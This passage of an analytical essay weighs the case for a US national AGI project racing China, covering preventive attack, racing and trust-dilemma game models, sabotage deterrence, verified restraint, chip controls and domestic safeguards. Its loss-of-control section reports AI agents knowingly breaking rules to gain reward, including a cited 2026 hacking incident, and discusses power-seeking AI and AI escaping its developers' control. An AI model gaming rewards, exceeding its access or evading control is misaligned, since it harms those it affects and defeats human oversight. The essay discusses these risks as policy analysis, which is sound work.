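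Successfully hiding an intelligence explosion would also be dangerous, however. If China learned about the explosion only once it was well under way, China would have weeks to respond instead of years, and an attack might be the only response fast enough to work.

Protecting the project from spies could also make an attack on it more likely. If Chinese spies can get in, China can keep pace and the race achieves little, but keeping them out gives China more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security would probably mean gathering people and computers in a few places, which a rival could destroy in a single strike.

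The remaining case is a rival that hopes to win. For China to have a real chance, the race would have to be very close. Neither country could then slow down to make its AI safe without falling behind, because there would be no lead like the one Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

But China could also know about the project, expect to lose and still not attack. It might expect to catch up soon afterwards, or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it. Either way, it would be doubting premise 1. If the United States believed premise 1 while China doubted it, an American project would be fairly safe from attack for as long as that difference lasted. This is a weak basis for a plan, because the United States would be relying on China to keep doubting the premise that made the project seem necessary.

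### How likely is an attack on a nuclear power?

A state that expected to lose might also hold back because attacking a nuclear power is so dangerous. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about preventive war partly for this reason. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that a cyberattack might not do enough damage to stop a project. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND.

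History mostly supports them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of these countries had nuclear weapons. American officials also studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb to retaliate with. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

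Katzke and Futerman reply that an attack need not be large. A rival could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit several Russian air bases and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. However, the two countries were already at war, so the case shows more about limits on retaliation than about what starts a war.

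A rival's calculation could also change as the project advanced. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders count nuclear war as a loss of 100 and American domination as a loss of 50. Suppose also that a strike on American data centres would have a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear war and, if it didn't, a 30 percent chance of stopping the project.

Early on, they give the project a 50 percent chance of success. Their expected loss is then 25 if they wait and 34 if they strike, so they wait. Of the 34, 20 comes from the risk of nuclear war and 14 from the risk that the project survives the strike and succeeds. Later, with an intelligence explosion under way, they put the project's chance of success at 95 percent. Their expected loss is now 47.5 if they wait and 46.6 if they strike, so striking is very slightly better.

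If a cyberattack were just as effective but only 10 percent likely to lead to nuclear war, they would prefer it once they put the project's chance of success above about 54 percent. Rendall and colleagues likewise think the danger would be greatest once an intelligence explosion was evident. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles.

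The race could also start a war that neither side planned. Because AI is hard to measure, each side could believe it was stronger. A state could enter a crisis without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Governments under pressure to decide quickly might hand more of their nuclear decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. An AI short of superintelligence might miss things a person would grasp at once. And fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to use their weapons in a crisis, even if Fearon is right that such a strike would fail.

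Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because both sides depend heavily on the island's chips.

Sarah Kreps is more hopeful. In "Racing toward Clarity", her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. States can easily misjudge each other while nobody knows how powerful AGI will be or who is ahead, and a faster race would shorten this period. She suggests that AGI might also help by giving leaders better information and by being less prone to human emotion and error.

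Clarity would help if it showed that neither side could dominate. American spy satellites had this effect in the 1960s, when they revealed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. But a race could just as well show that one state was six months from a decisive strategic advantage, and the rival would then have its strongest reason to attack. Kreps's argument therefore supports doubts about premise 1 more than it supports racing.

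### Haste and loss of control

A race could also end with an AI that nobody controls taking power. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour they want. But they can't see directly why a system behaves as it does, and one that behaves well in training may pursue something else later. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to gain a reward. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

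Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely, and more harmful, if premise 1 is true, though they don't estimate how likely it is. An AI that can overpower every army can also overpower the state that built it. One state's AI is most likely to get that far ahead of everyone else's if it improves extremely fast. Control methods that worked on a much weaker system might then fail, with little time to invent new ones.

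*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

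A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, *e* and µ both equal 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's ability. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and a win is worth *s* more than a loss. But in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, it now bears an extra point of risk. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is 0.5, so both teams settle on a 50 percent chance of disaster, although both would be better off if neither had cut its precautions.

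More generally, teams that know nothing about abilities choose *s* = µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. When all abilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. With µ equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
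| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Merging several laboratories into one national project reduces the number of teams, which usually lowers the risk. But if the government justifies the project by fear of China, it would probably increase enmity (*e*). With two teams, doubling *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, even when each team knows the other's ability.

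Knowledge of a rival's progress is dangerous in the model because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Espionage and boasting could both have this effect. This is another reason to doubt Kreps's hope that clarity would make the race more stable.

The formula for a leader's safety also gives Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" its best formal support, because a leader that is further ahead gives up less by being careful. With *e* equal to 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 10 percent, while one that is 0.9 ahead chooses 90 percent. But a rival that is far behind has little hope of winning, and Katzke and Futerman argue that this makes it more likely to attack.

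Aschenbrenner also has to assume that China would neither start a preventive war nor refuse the safety terms Washington offered it afterwards. The United States might be able to intimidate China into accepting them or overthrow its government, but Rendall and colleagues think this would be difficult.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some people do feel this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity if the first atomic test set fire to the atmosphere.

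The model's numbers are not forecasts, because it assumes that a team gains exactly as much speed as it gives up in safety, and that teams keep cutting safety until none can gain by cutting more. Real developers sometimes behave better, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September 2026 despite strong competitors. But American and Chinese national projects would find it much harder to trust each other than companies in one country do.

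### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A supporter could accept all these dangers and still feel forced to race, believing that if their country doesn't build AGI, a rival will. This reasoning treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better move whatever the rival does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, rejects this reading. So do Katzke and Futerman, who think racing is so dangerous that even a country racing alone would be worse off than if both sides held back.

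Their trust dilemma has these payoffs, with the American number first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table matches their explanation only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the column.)

Suppose the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better if 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. The United States could think it quite likely that China would race and still do better by holding back.

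This result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 12, racing would be worth 1 + 11*p*, which is always more than 10*p*. Racing would then be the best choice however much either side trusted the other, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

The value of winning alone depends on whether the winner avoids a war, keeps control of its AI and, if it is a democracy, remains one. Suppose that complete success is worth 20, any failure is worth 0 and the chance of success on each of the three is 80 percent. Racing alone is then worth 20 × 0.8³, or 10.24, which is just above the 10 for mutual restraint, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If each chance is 70 percent, racing alone is worth only 6.86, so the game becomes a trust dilemma, and restraint is best if *p* is above about 24 percent.

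The dividing line between the two kinds of game is a chance of about 79 percent at each step. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to tell 70 percent from 80 percent, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that the race is one kind or the other.

Katzke and Futerman's low payoff for mutual racing also makes restraint look safer than it might be. If both countries raced with an even chance of finishing first, and the chance at each of the three steps fell to 60 percent, racing would be worth half of 20 × 0.6³, or 2.16, instead of 1. Since racing alone is worth 6.86, restraint would then be the better choice only if *p* were above about 41 percent. A supporter who thinks a race would be unpleasant but survivable therefore has good reason to demand more trust before choosing restraint.

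Premise 5 matters here because each country's estimate of whether the other will hold back can change. Suppose Beijing will hold back only if it sees at least a 24 percent chance that Washington will too. It puts that chance at 40 percent, so it holds back. If Washington then announces a national AGI project and Beijing's estimate drops to 10 percent, the announcement will have made racing Beijing's best choice.

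Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state would build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to finish building it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If the United States doesn't build it, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese system equally disastrous whether or not China controls it. The United States therefore builds the system, because a 10 percent risk of disaster is better than a 20 percent risk.

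American restraint would instead be less risky than racing if it brought the chance of China building the system below 10 percent. This could happen if China was building mainly out of fear of the United States. The example also assumes that the United States is certain to finish first, but a government deciding whether to start a project can't be certain of that. If China had a 15 percent chance of winning the race anyway, the total risk from racing would be 0.85 × 10 percent plus 15 percent, or 23.5 percent, more than the 20 percent risk from holding back.

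*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a model less favourable to restraint. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI, so neither can prevent it by holding back. Both have the same information and agree about the benefits and dangers.

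Abraham and colleagues find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of acceleration. When the perceived risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

A rough game of this kind shows how perceived risk can change the outcome. Suppose the first country to develop AGI gets 10 points and the second gets 2. Each has an even chance of being first unless only one accelerates, in which case that country has an 80 percent chance. If an accelerating country develops AGI, both countries also lose points.

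If that cost is 2, each country gets 6 on average when both are careful and 4 when both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets 6.8 and leaves the other with 2, so accelerating is better whatever the other does. If the cost is 4, the countries face a trust dilemma. A country that accelerates alone gets 5.2, less than the 6 it gets when both are careful. But if one country accelerates, the other gets 2 by accelerating too and only 0.4 by staying careful.

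The RAND model does not allow the two countries to disagree about the cost. If the United States thinks it is 2 and China thinks it is 4, the United States accelerates whatever China does, and China, which would have preferred mutual care, accelerates in response. One government that takes the danger lightly is enough to start the race. An American president who calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax is therefore a problem even for a Chinese government that takes the danger seriously.

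The RAND model describes competition for a general lead better than it describes the full racing argument. In the model, the country that comes second still benefits from adopting the other's AGI, and neither country can attack the other. A later RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, and finds that these shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

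### What people do in simulated races

People don't always behave like the players in a mathematical model, so it helps to watch them play out a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* that facilitators ran over four years. Players explore possible futures for AI while dealing with national and corporate interests.

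The results mostly count against premise 5. Players made agreements and then broke them, and states that fell behind regularly attacked. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a state with no earlier treaty protecting its autonomy may see a rival's deployment of transformative AI as a threat to its existence and "feel justified in launching such attacks".

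A strike in these games kills nobody, and players who want an interesting game have little reason to spend two hours doing nothing. The evidence also comes from the facilitators' own experience, and their expectations could have influenced how they ran the sessions and what they remembered. We therefore can't infer the probability of a real attack from how often players attacked. The restraint of nuclear powers since 1945 is better evidence about preventive attack.

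The games are more convincing as evidence about motives. Katzke and Futerman derive the runner-up's reason to attack from a theory in which states care above all about survival, and players who weren't given that theory arrived at the same reason. The broken agreements should also worry critics of racing, because most of their alternatives require governments to keep promises they may have strong reasons to break.

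## Other ways to keep a rival from dominating

Some alternatives to racing don't require the rival to promise anything. For example, a government can threaten the rival's AI project or deny it chips. Premise 6 is that no alternative of either kind guards against the rival as well as racing does. A good alternative would stop a rival from dominating, concentrate less power than a national AGI project, and be hard to break.

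### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished.

Rivals have a motive to attack a national AGI project, because they face domination if it succeeds and possible extinction if its owners lose control. They also have the means, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that satellites can see and missiles can reach. Each state knows that its own data centres are just as exposed, so it has little to gain from starting a project. The threat of preventive attack, which makes such projects so dangerous, would therefore deter every state from trying.

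A state would begin with spying and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Schmidt founded the think tank that in January 2025 proposed Manhattan-style "moonshots", but two months later he and his co-authors rejected a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that China would see the site from space and would not wait passively for a victorious United States to dictate terms. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause, and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

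The danger of AI alone may not deter states from racing to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear state gains from striking first only if the prize is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *I* is the cost of acting, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and π is 50 percent, the prize must exceed 1,020. If π is only 10 percent, the prize must exceed 9,100, so it is very hard to gain by attacking a rival that can reliably retaliate. In the paper's model of the AGI race, holding back doesn't keep a state safe, because it loses everything if the leader controls its own AI and shares the disaster if the leader doesn't.

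### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, and doubt that sabotage meets them. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A rival might not see the decisive step if the work took place underground or across many scattered sites. The threat of sabotage may also lack credibility, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a nuclear response.

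David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and AI development slowed but never stopped.

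If a state believes that superintelligence will let it dominate the world, a possible delay is little reason not to try. The rival would therefore have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and this is much more likely to start a war. Abecassis also finds the argument about inspections circular, because rivals are supposed to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

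Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the critics wrongly judge sabotage by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which depends on surviving an attack and hitting back at the right enemy. Sabotage happens before the rival has anything to attack with, they argue, so it doesn't require a protected second strike, and it can deter even if nobody finds out who did it. They compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

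Their main red line is a very large number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They add that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid.

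They are right that sabotage doesn't need a second strike. Their comparison with Iran is weaker, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to respond with. Their red line has also become harder to apply since they wrote, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering at leading labs that outsiders would struggle to tell when humans stopped mattering to the work.

Delaney later estimated, for IAPS, how likely deterrence is to noticeably slow AI development. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Together these give about a 25 percent chance that deterrence would work.

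His estimate is about China deterring the United States, but premise 6 depends on whether the United States could deter China. That may be easier, because China has fewer advanced chips to lose and trains its best models partly in data centres abroad. The United States would still risk war with a nuclear power, and it would probably have to leave its own projects open to sabotage in return.

Deterrence would concentrate less power than a national project, since the labs could stay private and separate and no state would gain sole control. Intelligence services would gain some power, because they would do much of the spying and sabotage in secret. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States would also give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic, a drawback that supporters of racing take seriously.

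Deterrence looks unreliable as a permanent defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to slow AI development but not halt it. They warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only means of attack left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Deterrence may be more useful for gaining time to reach an agreement, which is how Hendrycks and Khoja describe it.

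### Mutual restraint that each side can check

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence and to check that neither does. Their description of the rivalry as a trust dilemma supports trying this, because it means each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could be confident enough that the other would hold back too.

Arms control is rare partly because inspections that show a state is keeping its word can also expose secrets that would make it vulnerable. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that the tradeoff is mildest when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones, and when a country's economy and armed forces don't already depend on the technology.

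Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails on both counts, so a treaty covering all AI probably wouldn't work. But they think superintelligence is different before anyone builds it, because a project to create it would need the very largest data centres and nothing yet depends on the result. A government could keep inspectors away from most military secrets by training frontier models and running its military AI in separate buildings.

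Inspectors would mainly monitor computing power, because frontier AI needs many specialised chips, which are harder to hide than ideas and data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes how governments can use this dependence, either by controlling where chips go or by changing their design so that the hardware helps with monitoring. Satellites and electricity records could help to find undeclared data centres, and inspectors could check that nobody was using the declared ones to train models beyond the agreed limit.

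Some of these devices are still at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot it is building on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot is meant to record the data passing between the chips and repeat some of the calculations to check that they match what the operator declared.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments needn't wait for new devices. Each country could place human inspectors inside the other's leading labs, with access to the buildings, computer code, staff messages and records of how each lab uses its chips. Most AI companies already collect these records. The inspectors could then enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, which satellites can't detect.

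The drawback is that each country would show its rival nearly everything. Choussat and Khoja reply that the labs' secrets leak anyway. But a Chinese inspector with this access at Anthropic or OpenAI might have learned about the weaknesses in internet cryptography as soon as the companies did. The United States would have to accept such losses or close some rooms to inspectors, which would give China a reason for suspicion.

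### How good the checks have to be

Katzke and Futerman argue that checks don't have to be perfect, because each side only needs to think it likely enough that the other is complying. In one version of the trust dilemma, the United States does better by holding back only if it thinks China is more than about 41 percent likely to do the same. Suppose the United States starts at 30 percent, and so would race, but then gets inspections that would catch a secret Chinese project 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspections find nothing, the chance that China is holding back rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68 percent, and holding back becomes the better choice for the United States.

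Better algorithms could make inspections less reliable. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that verification would become harder if developers needed much less computing power or could spread training across many sites. If inspections caught only 20 percent of secret projects, finding nothing would raise Washington's estimate of the chance that its rival has no secret project from 30 to only about 35 percent, and Washington would race after all.

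Decentralised training is still difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Efficiency gains are the greater worry, because as the computing power needed for a given result falls, smaller and smaller data centres could get around a fixed limit on computing power.

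A working agreement would prevent domination by leaving both sides without superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner objects to treaties because if one side cheated unnoticed, the honest side could end up worse off than if it had raced. The best answer is to set the limits well below the dangerous level, so that a cheater would need years to get from the limit to a system that gave it a decisive advantage.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its proposal would give up America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information. It also describes some risk of authoritarian misuse, though less than if development continues as it is. The paper still favors the agreement because, it argues, racing is more dangerous.

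### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most detailed plan for combining restraint with progress is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, and expect to find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips then go to licensed sites that both countries can audit. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

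AI development continues under a shared limit, which both countries raise at the same time. Existing companies still train and sell the models. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

In the scenario, China agrees partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. China's lag also makes it hard to win support for the deal in Washington, where the president has said that a slowdown would waste the American lead.

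The deal would also have to limit economic growth. If the US economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the US economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years, and the United States might then dominate without better AI. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

The plan's most obvious weakness is the missing 1.5 percent of chips. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, so the secret project has 1/200 of the computing power available for open research. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, the secret project could within five years train a system that would have needed 200 times as many chips at the start. The AI Futures Project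 expects a secret project to need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, partly because the plan improves AI mainly by adding chips, which can't leak to the secret project the way new algorithms could. The estimate therefore depends on the two countries holding back research as well as counting chips.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the deal would still require each country to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware, the rival's first declaration of its chips and whoever settles disputes. He adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken the rules, but can't give it a reason to keep following them as leaders and the balance of power change. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, inspectors could count the warheads well enough, but Russia suspended its participation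 in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains at length how the two countries would see each other's computers but gives them no procedure for making decisions. This matters most when they disagree about raising the ceiling. The more impatient country may leave if the other can veto an increase, but without a veto the ceiling would do little to restrain either of them.

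Compared with a national AGI project, Plan A would leave more companies in business and give the public access to their models. But two governments would together control nearly all the world's advanced chips, and other countries would have almost no vote. Each government could stop the other from dominating abroad, but neither would have much reason to protect the other's citizens from their own leaders. The plan also has AI systems take final control of nuclear weapons around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the systems are safe. If the researchers were wrong, taking that control back would be very hard.

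### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, neither the US nor China had publicly committed to limiting superhuman AI or to admitting the other's inspectors. The nearest precedent covered only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use them, but they created no way to verify compliance.

Support for stronger measures had grown within the AI industry. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the request. That autumn, however, government policy mostly moved away from international cooperation. China proposed export controls on its AI technology, and the United States restricted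 Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

Political difficulty alone is a poor reason to prefer a national AGI project to an agreement. A supporter of racing could reasonably say that a country can't rely on an agreement nobody is close to signing, but the United States doesn't have a national AGI project either. Both would take years and require a president to change course.

### Slowing the rival without a state project

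The United States can slow China without an agreement, through chip controls and better security at American labs. Anthropic's May 2026 essay, *2028*, called the chip controls "incredibly successful". Anthropic has a stake in the controls because it gains when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but China does have a chip shortage.

Stricter controls would deal mainly with smuggling and loopholes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the government to know where every advanced AI chip is, as it does with material for nuclear weapons. Exporters would report each resale, and software on the chips could confirm their location and disable any moved without permission. These rules wouldn't affect ordinary consumers, since an H100 chip costs about $40,000.

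Controls like these delay a rival's progress. If they left China with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have, and the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, China would reach each level of AI about 15 months later. By Aschenbrenner's reckoning, that might be enough for a decisive lead. It would also give American companies room to slow down for safety, if they chose to. The delay would shrink if Huawei's chips improved quickly, and it could vanish if China stole a finished model and had enough chips to run it.

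Better security therefore has to accompany the controls. If the government set a security standard and helped the labs meet it, that would achieve much of what premise 3 is meant to achieve while leaving the labs separate.

Export controls on chips would still concentrate some power. The few American companies with the most chips would be further ahead of everyone else, and officials who grant export licences would gain influence over those companies. But no official would command a single system more powerful than all others, so the danger of a power grab looks smaller than under a national project.

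However, a country can't rely fully on both security and deterrence. IAPS notes that a government that wanted mutual sabotage to work should not give its labs the highest level of protection, because rivals have to be able to look inside and interfere. Protecting its models is probably the better choice for the United States, which is ahead, but China would then have fewer ways to reassure itself short of an attack.

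Chip controls combined with strong security are the most serious challenge to premise 6, because they are already partly in place and directly slow China. Neither these measures nor a national project guarantees that China will stay behind. To show that a project is also needed, a supporter would have to explain what it adds that justifies the extra danger at home.

### A project that several countries share

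The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed ways for countries to build AGI together. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar use the example of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. They think it is a better model than the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes.

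An AGI project could be modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes but needed the support of other members for important decisions. Its partners contributed money and cooperation in return for access to a system that few of them could have built alone. In a similar AGI project, American companies could do much of the work, and other democracies could vote on how to use the result.

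A multinational project would be harder for one leader to take over than a national one, provided that the other members could stop a takeover. Voting rights would not be enough if all the data centres were in Nevada and American soldiers guarded them. The members could put data centres in several countries, or divide the keys that unlock the model so that no government could run it alone.

MacAskill himself worries about power concentration. If the leading democracies merged their efforts into one shared project, its leaders might face no comparable competitor outside China. Sharing control answers part of Hadshar and Davidson's objection to centralising, but it doesn't restore competition between labs.

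China's role is also difficult to settle. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later started a rival network, Intersputnik, which did little harm because two satellite systems can coexist. If China stayed out of an AGI project, it would face a larger and richer opponent and might race harder or attack. If it joined, neither side could easily get ahead in secret, but the members would have to trust a government that the project's supporters want to guard against. A coalition of democracies would therefore do more to make premise 4 true than to provide an alternative to the race.

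### Safeguards if a national project goes ahead

If a president starts a national project anyway, several safeguards could make a power grab at home harder, though some would slow the work.

The government could keep several developers instead of merging them. The developers could test one another's systems for hidden loyalties, and officials who wanted something unlawful would have to persuade more than one company. However, each developer would have less computing power than a merged project. In the earlier example, merging three equal companies put the American effort five and a half months ahead after allowing for the disruption. Keeping them separate would give up that gain, but it would also give China less reason to merge its own labs.

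Outside auditors would delay the project less if they worked inside it from the start. A full audit that began only after a model was finished might delay it by weeks or months, but an auditor who had followed the training could finish much sooner. The auditors would need security clearances and would have to report to Congress as well as the president, because a leader planning a power grab could otherwise suppress their findings.

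Developers could also train the AI to refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn against "AI henchmen" that obey their owners even when told to break the law. They argue that AI agents should have legal duties of their own, especially when they do government work. The training might add little delay if it began early. Supporters of racing will worry more that the AI could wrongly refuse an order in battle, a concern the Washington court shared in Anthropic's case.

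Developers would also have to decide in advance whose reading of the law the AI follows if, for example, the president says an order is lawful and a court disagrees. Auditors would have to check that nobody had trained a secret exception into the AI. IAPS suggests another rule, under which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments or build a successor without the same restriction. This might reassure China, but an American president may not want to give up the option of using AI against a foreign government.

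Finally, the branches of government could divide control. The president could run the project day to day, while Congress wrote the rules for the AI and had to approve any change to them. A court of judges who have security clearances could settle disputes. To prevent secret changes, the system could require digital keys from two branches before anyone altered its instructions. Congress and the courts would also need access to equally capable AI so that the project's leaders couldn't outthink them. Routine work wouldn't have to slow down much, but approval could take days or weeks in a crisis, which is when a president would most want to bypass it.

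A supporter of racing can weigh the delay safeguards cause against the danger they remove. In the earlier illustration, a rushed American project had an 85 percent chance of getting there first and, if it did, a 20 percent chance of ending in tyranny. A Chinese win had a 60 percent chance of ending in tyranny, so the total risk was 26 percent. Suppose safeguards cut the risk from an American win to 10 percent but slow the project enough to lower its chance of winning to 80 percent. The total risk falls to 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 60%, or 20 percent. The safeguards would lower the total risk as long as the American project's chance of winning stayed above 68 percent.

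The answer changes for someone who trusts American institutions more. If the risk of an American power grab were only 2 percent and safeguards halved it, they would stop being worthwhile once the delay lowered the chance of winning from 85 percent to a little below 84. The supporter and the critics therefore disagree mainly about how likely an American power grab is, because the value of the safeguards depends much more on that than on the length of the delay.
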